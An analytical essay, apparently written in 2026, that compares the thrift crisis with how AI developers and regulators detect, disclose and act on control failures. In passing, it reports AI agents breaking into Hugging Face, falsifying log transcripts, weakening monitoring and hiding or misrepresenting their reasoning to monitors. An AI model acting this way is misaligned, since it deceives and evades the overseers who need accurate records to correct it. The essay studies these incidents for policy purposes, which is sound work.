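Old logs are the best place to start, because they cover failures that no outsider saw. OpenAI's review had already turned up the Medicare breach. OpenAI also tried its newer monitors on the old records and concluded that the system it was using by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. No such monitor was running on those tests at the time.

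This result is encouraging, but the test was generous because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at spotting that kind of behaviour. They may do worse on a failure that nobody has described yet. In its technical guide, *Misalignment monitoring*, OpenAI warns customers that monitoring can miss problems and flag legitimate activity.

A search of billions of runs also doesn't show how many failures it missed, but a random sample could help estimate the number. If skilled reviewers closely examined 10,000 randomly chosen runs that the monitors had passed as clean, and found no failures, they could be about 95% confident that the failure rate among such runs is below 3 in 10,000. Across a billion such runs, that would still allow up to 300,000 undetected failures. Reviewers would need a much larger sample, or would need to concentrate on runs in which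 an agent had access to something valuable.

Two separate searches of the same territory can give another estimate. If one search finds A cases, another finds B, and C cases are on both lists, the total is roughly

A × B / C

Satter and Seetharaman report that Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI counted 18 previously undisclosed sites that the agents had used, and that Von Arx's group counted 23. If 14 sites were on both lists (an invented figure), the estimated total would be 18 × 23 / 14, or about 30, and the two groups together would have found 27 of them. If only 9 were on both lists, the estimate would be 46, and they would have found 32.

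The formula assumes that finding a site in one search makes it no more likely to turn up in the other. People who search for the same phrases will find the same conspicuous sites and miss the others, so the estimate will be too low. Comparing the outsiders' list with what OpenAI finds in its logs would be more useful, since the two searches start from different evidence. If outsiders kept finding incidents that OpenAI had missed, that would suggest its search was inadequate.

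Developers could also insert records of deliberate misbehaviour into their logs and count how many the monitors catch. If a monitor catches 60% of the planted cases and has found 30 real ones, the total number of real cases may be around 50. The total will be higher if real cases are harder to spot than planted ones, which seems likely when an agent has tried to hide what it did.

All of these methods assume that the logs are complete and accurate. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the Hugging Face attack on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, working at OpenAI's offices and within limits that OpenAI set. They had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, but a small fraction of the relevant activity was missing. There was so much material that they had to leave much of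 the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

They also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the evaluated transcripts, so that the record showed a different command from the one the agent had run. The falsification they detected was small in scale and did not stop them reconstructing the attack, but they may have missed other cases. This is a reason to take less comfort from METR's earlier finding that no agent in its catalogue had effectively erased the evidence from its logs.

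Developers would have to re-test old models with newer methods to find a disposition that no situation has yet triggered, and they can do that only if they keep the models. Nolan reports that in OpenAI's evaluations, the written reasoning of Astra, the model it released in September, revealed substantially less about possible misbehaviour than its predecessor's did. If that continues, a developer that re-reads its 2026 logs in a few years may learn more about its old models than it can learn about its newer models from their logs.

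## Whether AI developers have the thrift owners' reasons to delay

The officials Kane describes delayed to protect their careers. The owners of an insolvent thrift delayed because it gave them a chance to recover their money at somebody else's risk. Economists call this "gambling for resurrection", and Romer and Weingast think it may largely explain why the thrifts' losses grew so quickly. An AI developer that discovers a control failure must also choose whether to stop or carry on, but it has different things to lose.

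### Why the owners of an insolvent thrift gambled

Suppose a thrift has $90 of assets and $100 of deposits. If its supervisor closes it today, the owners get nothing and the insurer pays $10. But if it stays open, the owners can put all $90 into a property venture that is equally likely to end up worth $115 or $45.

| | Assets | Owners receive | Insurer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bet | $90 | $0 | $10 |
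| The bet succeeds | $115 | $15 | $0 |
| The bet fails | $45 | $0 | $55 |
| Average with the bet | $80 | $7.50 | $27.50 |

The venture turns $90 into $80 on average, but the owners should still want it because they keep any winnings and leave the losses to the insurer. Their expected gain rises from zero to $7.50, while the insurer's expected loss rises by $17.50. Of that $17.50, $7.50 goes to the owners and $10 is lost in the venture. The owners can make this bet only while the thrift is open, so they have a reason to resist any honest valuation that would close it.

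The bet suits the owners because their stake in the thrift is already worthless, limited liability protects the rest of their wealth, and a guarantor will repay the depositors. Without the guarantor, depositors would withdraw their money before the owners could gamble with it.

Owners of a solvent thrift can also gain from gambling if they have little capital to lose. If the thrift had $120 of assets, its owners would have $20 of capital. The same bet, which adds $25 or subtracts $45, would leave them with $45 or nothing, or $22.50 on average, so they would still gain by taking it. Refusing would be better for them only if they had more than $25 of capital. A thrift that just met the 3% requirement was solvent, but its owners had little more to lose than the owners of a zombie.

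Caution was also unlikely to save an insolvent thrift. Such a thrift pays interest on more money than it has invested, as Garcia (1988) explains in *The FSLIC Is "Broke" in More Ways Than One*. If deposits cost 8%, the thrift in the example must earn 8.9% on its $90 of assets just to cover the interest. With only $60 of assets it would need 13.3%, and investments that pay so much more than deposits are usually risky. Managers of insolvent thrifts expected to lose their jobs unless the thrift recovered, so they had little reason to avoid the risk.

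Garcia's figures fit this account. Nationwide, insolvent thrifts held larger shares of commercial loans, land development loans and direct investments than other thrifts, and fewer home mortgages. But the figures don't prove that insolvency caused the gambling, since some of these thrifts may have become insolvent because of those loans and investments.

### What an AI developer could lose

The leading AI developers are far from worthless, so they can lose a great deal by gambling. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic were both reportedly preparing trillion-dollar stock offerings (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

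Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion can skip a safety delay. It gains $10 billion if nothing goes wrong, but there is a chance q of a disaster that destroys the company. Skipping the delay benefits its shareholders on average if

(1 − q) × 10 > q × 1,000, or equivalently q < 10 / 1,010 ≈ 1%

The limit depends heavily on what the developer is worth and on whose losses it has to count:

| Who is deciding | Skipping the delay pays if the chance of disaster is below |
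|---|---|
| A developer worth $1 trillion | 1% |
| A developer worth $20 billion | 33% |
| A developer worth nothing | 100% |
| A developer worth $1 trillion that also counts $10 trillion of harm to outsiders | 0.09% |

The thrift comparison therefore fits a struggling developer much better than a leading one. A company that has fallen behind and is running out of money may see a risky release as its only hope of survival. Mowshowitz raised a related worry in his newsletter thezvi in August, writing that SpaceX had no safety team and that it was fortunate that less careful companies had so far also been less capable.

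Limited liability makes little difference to a rich developer in an ordinary incident, because the developer could afford to compensate a company that its agents had hacked. Limited liability matters when the harm could exceed everything the developer owns. If the chance of disaster is 0.5%, the $1 trillion developer in the table gains by skipping the delay, although the world as a whole would lose heavily. A rich developer then has the same reason to gamble as the thrift owners had, even though it is solvent.

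AI developers have no equivalent of FSLIC to repay their investors, which should make the investors more careful than insured savers were. But the people a disaster would harm are in a weaker position than FSLIC was. They never agreed to carry the risk, they collect no premiums, and they can't close the company. Unlike FSLIC's losses, theirs may not appear in anyone's accounts.

Competition makes gambling more attractive. Nolan describes OpenAI and Anthropic as competing to look attentive to safety while trying not to slow down so much that customers leave for a more capable rival. If a delay would cost the $1 trillion developer $50 billion because customers left, the highest chance of disaster it would accept would rise from 1% to 4.8%. If all the leading developers delayed together, customers would have no better alternative, and that maximum would fall back towards 1%.

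Many people at these companies seem to see the problem this way. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", that asked the US government to help build a mechanism for slowing AI development if necessary. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist were among the signers, and both companies endorsed the letter. If a company could pause alone without putting itself at a disadvantage, there would be much less need for such a mechanism.

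### When silence pays

A developer's high value gives it a reason to prevent control failures, but can also give it a reason to hide one that has already happened. Suppose disclosure would cost the developer $5 billion in delays and lost sales, and being caught after hiding the failure would cost $20 billion. By Kane's formula, the developer would expect to lose less by hiding the failure if the chance of being caught is below 5/20, or 25%.

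If the thrift's owners have broken no law, they end up with nothing whether they confess or are caught, so staying silent is better for them unless exposure is certain. An AI developer has more reason than they do to confess, as long as it thinks the truth will probably come out.

A stock offering can temporarily give an AI developer's managers more reason to stay silent about a failure than to disclose it. If a developer worth $1 trillion sells new shares for $50 billion, and news of a failure would lower the company's value by 4%, the buyers would pay about $2 billion less for the same shares. Waiting until after the sale shifts that loss to the new shareholders, though they can sue if they find out later. The thrifts' owners had no comparable date after which disclosure would cost them less.

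The company's own staff make silence harder. If 24 employees know about a failure and each has a 5% chance of telling a reporter, the chance that at least one will is about 71%, above the 25% limit. Employees can also leave. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, as arguing that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers if it had not paused its work in August. OpenAI's heads of safety systems and ethics had both recently left, though Axios doesn't give their reasons. Losing staff hurts an AI developer more than it hurt a thrift, which still had its loans, because the developer depends on a small number of people whom any competitor would hire.

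OpenAI's disclosure page doesn't fit this calculation neatly. The company reported within weeks that agents had weakened its monitoring, although outsiders were unlikely to find out. One possible reason is that each further disclosure does less damage to its reputation. A reader who already knows of 17 cases will not think much worse of the company after the eighteenth, and regular disclosure makes it look candid. But this applies only to cases that resemble the earlier ones. Admitting a new and much more alarming failure could still cost the company billions.

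### Pauses in 2026

Insolvent thrifts often grew as fast as they could, whereas OpenAI deliberately slowed down in the summer of 2026. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company responded to the Hugging Face break-in by stopping its most advanced models from doing research tasks in which they could run code or reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at the time of publication on 18 August.

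OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access in September. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported on 24 October that training had restarted.

These measures are expensive. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring takes about 20% as much computing as the activity being monitored, so monitoring $50 million of computing would cost another $10 million. Experts consulted by Fortune (2026) estimated that the computing used to investigate the Hugging Face hack cost between $4 million and $15 million. But OpenAI kept working on products for customers, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the slowdown would affect later releases and that good new models were still coming soon, so customers had little immediate reason to leave.

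Anthropic's position was harder to follow. On 14 August, four days before OpenAI's announcement, it said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. About two weeks later, it revealed that it had paused training of some unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July. If that pause began soon after the incidents, it was still under way or had just ended when Anthropic said that none was needed. The two statements may have concerned different models, but the first gave no sign that any training had been paused.

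The pauses count against the idea that these developers are gambling as the thrift owners did, but they are weaker evidence of good faith than they may appear, because the summer pauses followed incidents that had already harmed or alarmed outsiders. Roon, a commentator on X who is widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, welcomed them and added, "Next time let’s do it proactively". The September pause is somewhat better evidence of caution, since limited internet access is a much smaller failure than a break-in at another company.

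Self-interest may explain the pauses just as well. Mowshowitz quotes Joshua Saxe, who argues that no sensible company wants to train models that hack their own containers and expose the company to lawsuits. On this view, OpenAI paused because pausing had come to serve its interests better than carrying on. Mowshowitz partly agrees, but he thinks OpenAI had long taken less care than even self-interest required.

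If he is right, the payoffs in the examples above do not fully explain the developers' behaviour. A thrift owner who gambled understood his own interests, whereas a company that neglects cheap precautions against a failure that would cost it far more has misjudged its own. Barkett and colleagues' account of normalisation describes that mistake better than Kane's account of a calculating official.

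Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions, and said that companies should use the extra time to build serious preventative controls, which still seemed to be missing. Outsiders can't check how much a pause slowed a company down, since they don't know what it had planned.

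### What staff told Axios in November

By the autumn, the most worrying models were not available to the public. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report published on 24 November, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. In internal tests, these models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control. The most advanced had sometimes hidden their reasoning completely or written a misleading version for the people monitoring them.

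Some insiders thought researchers could solve these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Researchers and employees who understood what a release would mean said they feared executives would choose profit over safety. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to do more security work.

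The sources were anonymous, and worried people are more likely than others to talk to a reporter. "Many employees" could mean a few dozen or most of the staff. Still, neither company disputed the sources' claims about the models in the replies Mills quotes. In terms of the five stages from failure to action, these insiders believed they knew of a serious problem, but the companies had acknowledged it only in general terms. For example, Altman had said in August that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". That statement doesn't identify the models or describe what they do, so it resembles an admission that thrifts in general were in trouble.

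Staff at both companies were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. This would protect customers from a faulty model, but it would also lead to the outcome Cotra feared, in which outsiders see little of the best systems. Because a failure would be less likely to be exposed, the developer would benefit more often from staying silent about it. The developer would also have a strong reason to keep using the model. An Anthropic mathematician had already used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and a company that shut down such a model would give up a great deal. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

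Even clear proof of misbehaviour might not persuade a developer to stop using a model. Buck Shlegeris argues this in Redwood Research's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option*, which concerns models that secretly work against their developers. He accepts that a responsible company might keep using such a model if its work greatly reduced the danger from other AI systems, but thinks a company might also do so without a good reason. He thinks the company should disclose the discovery and stop nearly all use of any model at least as capable as the one it caught, until independent experts agree that resuming use would reduce the risk. He doubts that companies would be this careful.

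A thrift owner could similarly argue that closure would waste a business that might soon recover, and sometimes this was true. But in both cases, the person making the argument benefits if others accept it, which is why Shlegeris wants experts without a conflict of interest to decide.

### Investigators who depend on an invitation

Independent reviewers are hard to find because the company under review usually decides whether to give them access. A thrift chose and paid its own outside auditor, so an auditor who objected to the accounts risked losing a client. The investigators from METR and Redwood Research took no payment from OpenAI for examining the Hugging Face attack, although they accepted free use of its models, worth about $400,000, for their analysis. They depended on OpenAI mostly for access.

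Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI limited their inquiry to 26 June to 13 July, and that they concentrated on the last week. They did not examine earlier incidents in training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure or how OpenAI conducted its own investigation. Their report therefore can't show which managers knew about the agents' activity or when they knew, and the length of the recognition lag depends on that.

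OpenAI could also remove any non-public information before publication, and it allowed the investigators to print only thirty excerpts of the agents' original reasoning. They worked at its offices for six days in total. Much of their analysis was done by AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators did not catch these analysis agents lying, but were not confident they would have noticed.

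Critics thought these terms too restrictive. Nolan reports that Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, said they made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. He compared it to a plane crash inquiry in which someone had already destroyed the wreckage and the investigators had only days to read thousands of pages of logs. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wrote to OpenAI that he was "deeply concerned about the limited scope". David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, said that groups such as METR need the companies' permission to do their work and so must consider how much scrutiny they can apply without losing it. He wanted dozens of people with no relationship to the company to have as much time and access as they needed.

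Wijk and colleagues concede part of this in their report. They write that METR depends on good working relationships with developers, and that they were aware their work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. This affected some of their drafting, editing and redaction decisions. But they stand by their substantive conclusions, and state that OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions beyond what the report discloses. They add that OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. The original plan allowed only two days at OpenAI's offices, but the company invited them back twice, the second time to provide fuller data after they had complained of gaps.

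This is a good answer to anyone who suspects that the published findings are false, but a weaker one to Krueger and Casar, whose main complaint is about what the investigators could not examine. An honest report on one week of activity can still mislead the public about the whole affair, just as someone could value a thrift's best loans accurately and learn little about whether it was solvent.

In some ways a thrift's auditor was freer than METR. He worked to professional standards that his client could not rewrite, and if the client withheld important records, he was supposed to say so or refuse to approve the accounts. Investors who relied on a careless audit might be able to sue him, which gave him a reason to be strict. He could also replace a lost client more easily. An auditor with fifty clients paying equal fees would lose 2% of his income if one left, but only a handful of companies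 build the most advanced AI models, so METR would lose much of what it studies if one stopped cooperating.

After the incident, METR also urged independent investigations into the root causes of misbehaviour by AI agents, The Decoder reported. If the law required developers to admit such investigators, the investigators could write a critical report without risking future access, though somebody would still have to decide how much they could see and publish.

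## Whether AI regulators have the thrift supervisors' reasons to look away

A government agency would have to enforce any law requiring AI developers to admit independent investigators, and the thrift crisis shows that the agency might not. Thrift supervisors had examiners, quarterly reports and the power to close insolvent institutions, yet they left hundreds open. They could not afford the closures, they had a duty to help the industry, elected officials pressed them to be lenient, and they probably feared for their own reputations. AI regulators in 2026 share some of these reasons, but several governments have acted in ways that one would not expect from the thrift crisis.

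### Money, promotion and Congress

The Federal Home Loan Bank Board regulated thrifts and also ran their deposit insurer, FSLIC, so closing a thrift exposed a hidden loss that the Board's own fund had to pay. In July 1985 the Board's economists estimated that dealing with the thrifts already insolvent at the end of 1984 would cost more than $15 billion. Romer and Weingast report that FSLIC had assets of $5.5 billion at the time. The Board's chairman, Edwin Gray, told senators that the estimate was a worst case and very unlikely to come true. Three months later he asked Congress for about $15 billion. Romer and Weingast think he changed course largely because people inside the agency knew that the fund was going broke and that Gray would be blamed if he did nothing. In Kane's terms, Gray had almost no chance left of a clean getaway, so he now had more to gain by telling the truth.

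The managers of smaller insurance funds behaved in much the same way. Kane shows that the people who ran Maryland's fund, like those in Ohio, knew well before it failed in May 1985 that important clients were insolvent. They repeatedly rejected their staff's proposals to publicise the problem and rein the clients in, and on 29 April Maryland's managers were still refusing to acknowledge how bad it was. But Kane also mentions state funds in Pennsylvania and North Carolina that adjusted successfully, so an insurer with weak clients doesn't always hide the problem until it fails.

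The Bank Board also existed partly to help thrifts. Congress set up the Home Loan Bank system in 1932 to give them the services that ordinary banks got from the Federal Reserve. It added FSLIC two years later, as part of a deal to win the thrifts' support for a housing law. Romer and Weingast describe the Board as close to a textbook case of capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. The Board issued rules that raised thrifts' profits and helped keep commercial banks out of their business. The desire to help an industry is hard to isolate as a motive for leniency, because an agency with a duty to promote the industry also hears mostly from it and might be lenient simply because it believes what it hears.

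Romer and Weingast put most of the blame for the delay of 1985–87 on Congress and some on the White House. Between 1982 and 1984 the number of examiners and supervisors fell slightly while the thrifts grew quickly, so the assets per examiner rose from about $500 million to about $730 million. The White House budget office refused the Board's request for a much bigger budget for 1985. The Board got round this by moving its examiners to the regional Home Loan Banks, whose budgets the White House did not control, and by 1986 their number had more than doubled.

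Congress was harder to bypass. In 1986 the House majority leader, Jim Wright of Texas, took a bill to replenish FSLIC's funds off the calendar after Texas bankers and property developers complained about the regulators. He put it back only after Gray assured him that regulators would cooperate with ailing Texas thrifts. In 1987 Wright's message to Democrats on the banking committee was "no forbearance, no bill", as one newspaper summed it up.

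The 1987 law that gave FSLIC $10.8 billion allowed it to raise no more than $3.75 billion in any year. It also let thrifts in depressed regions stay open with capital of 0.5% of assets instead of 3%. An earlier attempt to give FSLIC $15 billion had failed in the House by 258 votes to 153. Romer and Weingast analysed that vote and found that healthy thrifts seem to have done more to defeat the money than sick ones, because healthy thrifts would have had to pay for it through higher insurance charges. They estimated the chance that a typical Democrat outside the banking committee would support the larger sum:

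| Healthy thrifts per congressional district in his state | Chance of voting for $15 billion |
|---|---|
| 1 | 41% |
| 5 (about the average) | 31% |
| 10 | 19% |

Donations from the industry's political committees had no clear independent association with the vote. The thrift counts are state averages, so they only roughly measure the pressure on any one congressman. Still, the pattern suggests that thrift owners did not simply buy leniency. Romer and Weingast call the politicians' behaviour "absolutely ordinary". Taxpayers, who would pay most of the bill, were not organised, and agencies often predict disaster when they want more money.

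### A supervisor who fears for his reputation

Boot and Thakor (1993), in *Self-Interested Bank Regulation*, showed how concern for reputation could make a supervisor too lenient even if he has no debt to hide and nobody is pressing him. In their model, a supervisor must stop a bank from taking bad risks and close it if it goes bad anyway. Some supervisors are better than others at preventing bad risks, and the public can't tell which kind it has. Since banks go bad more often under a poor supervisor, the public takes a closure as a sign that the supervisor did a bad job of preventing those risks.

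Some invented numbers show the effect. Suppose that half of all supervisors are good, and that a bank gets into serious trouble 10% of the time under a good one and 30% of the time under a poor one. If the supervisor closes the bank, the chance that he is a good one falls from 50% to

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 25%

If no bank closes, the public's estimate rises to about 56%. Now suppose that a troubled bank has a 30% chance of recovering if the supervisor leaves it open. If he waits, he can expect the public to rate his chance of being good at

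0.3 × 56% + 0.7 × 25% ≈ 34%

That is better than the 25% he gets by closing the bank now, so he waits. The result is almost the same if the public understands that supervisors delay, because people then learn only slightly less from seeing a bank stay open. The insurer's expected loss grows as he waits, as in the earlier example of the thrift that gambled, but the supervisor doesn't pay it. In Boot and Thakor's model, bankers foresee his leniency and take more risk from the start.

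The result depends on how much a late failure hurts the supervisor. If people knew he had delayed, and so rated him at 10% instead of 25% after a late failure, waiting would give him an expected rating of about 24%, and he would do slightly better to close the bank at once. Publishing what supervisors knew, and when, could therefore shorten the delay without changing their powers.

Boot and Thakor's account is theoretical, and I know of no test that cleanly separates this motive from the others in the thrift crisis. Gray's reversal in 1985 fits their account and Kane's equally well.

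### The same bank under two supervisors

A better-designed test of leniency comes from ordinary American banks some years later. It is hard to show that one supervisor is more lenient than another, because weak banks may choose a lenient supervisor, or the lenient supervisor may happen to work where the economy is healthy. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) avoids this problem by comparing the ratings that state and federal supervisors gave the same bank when they examined it in turn. The law fixed the rotation in advance, usually at 12 or 18 months, and both used the same scale, from 1 for the soundest banks to 5 for the weakest.

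Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors, who then partly reversed the downgrades by raising ratings more often. Banks also reported worse loans, lower profits and more capital under federal supervisors, which suggests that tougher supervision led banks to report more of their problems. In states where supervisors were more lenient relative to federal ones, more banks failed and fewer repaid government aid.

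This is strong evidence that who supervises a bank affects how soon its problems are recorded, but much weaker evidence for Kane's explanation. Agarwal and colleagues found that state supervisors gave more weight to the local economy and, to some extent, had fewer resources. They found no support for the idea that state supervisors were lenient out of self-interest, such as hope of a job at a bank, so sincere concern for local borrowers can evidently delay recognition too.

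### Which motives apply to AI

No government agency insures AI losses the way FSLIC insured deposits. A regulator that restricts a model doesn't have to pay the developer's victims or admit that its own fund is empty, so it lacks what was probably FSLIC's strongest motive to look away. Regulators could acquire that motive if a government agreed to cover catastrophic AI losses, as CSIS recommends.

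Governments also have a duty to promote AI, as thrift supervisors did with thrifts, but they spread it over several agencies. The Trump administration called its July 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race". That month the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. President Trump had already announced OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project at the White House, and in December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In Europe, Fortune (2026) describes a "tech sovereignty" strategy that combines digital regulation with record investment in AI infrastructure. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI law, has a scientific adviser whose remit includes "innovation and adoption" as well as testing. Officials in such governments may find it awkward to say that a leading national developer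 has lost control of its models, or that their own ministry uses one of those models.

Pressure from legislators has so far been mixed. Nearly every congressional district had thrifts, while the leading AI developers are in a handful, so few members of Congress have one as a local employer. According to Nolan, Congressman Pat Ryan responded to the German wiki episode by promising hearings if Democrats won the House. The AI industry has a counterpart to the thrifts' lobby in Leading the Future, a political fund that investors and executives launched in 2025 with more than $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law. Romer and Weingast's analysis is a reason not to assume such money decides votes, but it covers only one vote, on a different subject.

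Reputation is a weak motive for most AI regulators, because they are new and have approved very little. In Boot and Thakor's model, closing a bank hurts the supervisor's reputation because it reveals that he monitored badly. An agency that has never examined an AI model has no such record to protect. This will change if governments begin to test AI models before release and let the developers say so. An agency that passed a model in March would be embarrassed to announce in September that it had a dangerous disposition all along.

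Many AI regulators also lack any duty to look. A thrift examiner who ignored an insolvent thrift had reports on it in his own files and chose not to act on them. Nobody at an AI regulator had a similar file on the German wiki. Outside researchers found it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, rather than the AI Office or anyone else whose job was to watch. The delay may be just as long in both cases, but better incentives or less discretion, which would help with an official who looks away, would not give one who cannot see the staff, access and legal duty to search that he needs.

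### What the law makes developers report

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that, as of July 2025, only China and the European Union required developers to report incidents involving general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task.

The AI Act's *Article 55* requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". It does not include the deadlines that Nolan attributes to it in a press account, which are 15 days for a serious incident and two days for the most severe. A 15-day limit does appear in the AI Act's *Article 73* (2024), but that article covers "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category. The law firm Freshfields notes that the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 does not deal with the duty in Article 55.

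The day counts for general-purpose models come from the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which developers can choose to sign. Article 55 lets them rely on such a code to show that they comply, and those who don't sign must satisfy the Commission in some other way. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed. The code sets these limits for a first report:

| If the model contributed to | Days after the developer becomes aware |
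|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft or escape of a model | 5 |
| A person's death | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 |

A reasonable suspicion that the model was involved is enough to require a report. The developer must then send an update at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. It must also keep its records for at least five years, which would help anyone later measuring the recognition lag.

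These limits, like the deadlines in OpenAI's disclosure framework, start only when the developer becomes aware of an incident. If the five-day limit applied to the Medicare breach, which OpenAI had recorded by 12 August, it expired on 17 August, 24 days before OpenAI emailed the Australian agency. But the report would have gone to EU regulators, not to the Australian government or the public.

It is also uncertain which failures count. The wiki episode involved no theft or measurable harm, so The Next Web argues that it has no obvious deadline. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers think this exemption puts testing out of the law's reach. The model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in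 was an internal research model that OpenAI never released.

Article 55, however, requires developers to assess risks that may come from the "development" of their most powerful models as well as from their use, and the code calls for tracking incidents over a model's whole life. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be. This uncertainty matters because the best-documented failures of 2026 happened in training and tests, and developers may keep more of their strongest models internal.

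OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office, but it is less clear whether it reported the wiki incident. On 7 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that the Commission had received an incident report about the wiki, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). Eleven days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* said that OpenAI had not reported it. Regnier's statement is on the record and other outlets also carried it, so OpenAI probably filed a report. But he would not say when the report was filed, and whether the company met the standard of "without undue delay" depends on that date. If the report arrived only after Reuters published its story, the law did not make the company disclose anything sooner.

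In another case Euractiv describes, researchers said in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, a public software library, in May and had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the rest. The Commission told Euractiv that it knew about the case but had received no formal report. OpenAI may have been right that none was due, but the developer makes that judgment first and can do so without telling anyone.

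American law covers even less. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office. A loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury, and the break-in at Hugging Face caused neither. The act also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The October case in which OpenAI's agents weakened its monitoring comes closer to this, although OpenAI would be the first to judge whether the risk had risen. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour limit but was not due to take effect until January 2027.

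Tyler Johnston, who runs the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Nolan that the American transparency laws passed so far "wouldn't actually cover these events", and he wanted legislators to extend them. Thrift supervisors, by contrast, had a capital rule that plainly applied to insolvent thrifts, and they chose to weaken it or not to enforce it.

### How governments used their powers in 2026

European regulators moved quickly once they had formal powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the AI Office could deal with developers only informally until 2 August 2026. This weakness was clear in the spring, when the Commission wanted access to Anthropic's Mythos model. According to the privacy association IAPP, Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short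 notice. The Commission said it would get access, if needed, when its powers began in August.

By 26 August the European Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Constantin, citing Euronews, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily handed over documents about their agents' break-ins, and that the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. The requests covered security, outside testing and how the companies monitor their models. On 9 October the Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

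This is hard to reconcile with a prediction of forbearance. Thrift supervisors accepted figures they had reason to doubt, while the AI Office rejected what two of the world's most valuable AI companies had offered. But requesting information is easy for the regulator, and the harder test will come if the answers show a company broke the law. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum is $1.5 billion.

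Such a fine would probably not change whether a developer stays silent. In the earlier example, where disclosure would cost $5 billion and exposure $20 billion, silence was cheaper on average if the chance of being caught was below 25%. Adding the full fine to the cost of exposure lowers that threshold only to about 23%. Better detection would discourage silence more than the fine would. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a secure channel through which people who work with AI developers can report violations. If enough of them use it, the chance of being caught could rise well above 25%.

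The AI Office may also be too small for the work. Before its powers began, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. That is little more than one safety employee for each company that received a request. Fortune reported at the end of July that the EU was expanding the office. A staff shortage would cause delays whatever the officials' motives, as it did when thrift examiners fell behind the industry's growth.

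The American government acted more forcefully but gave less explanation. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that these steps amount to a licensing system in practice.

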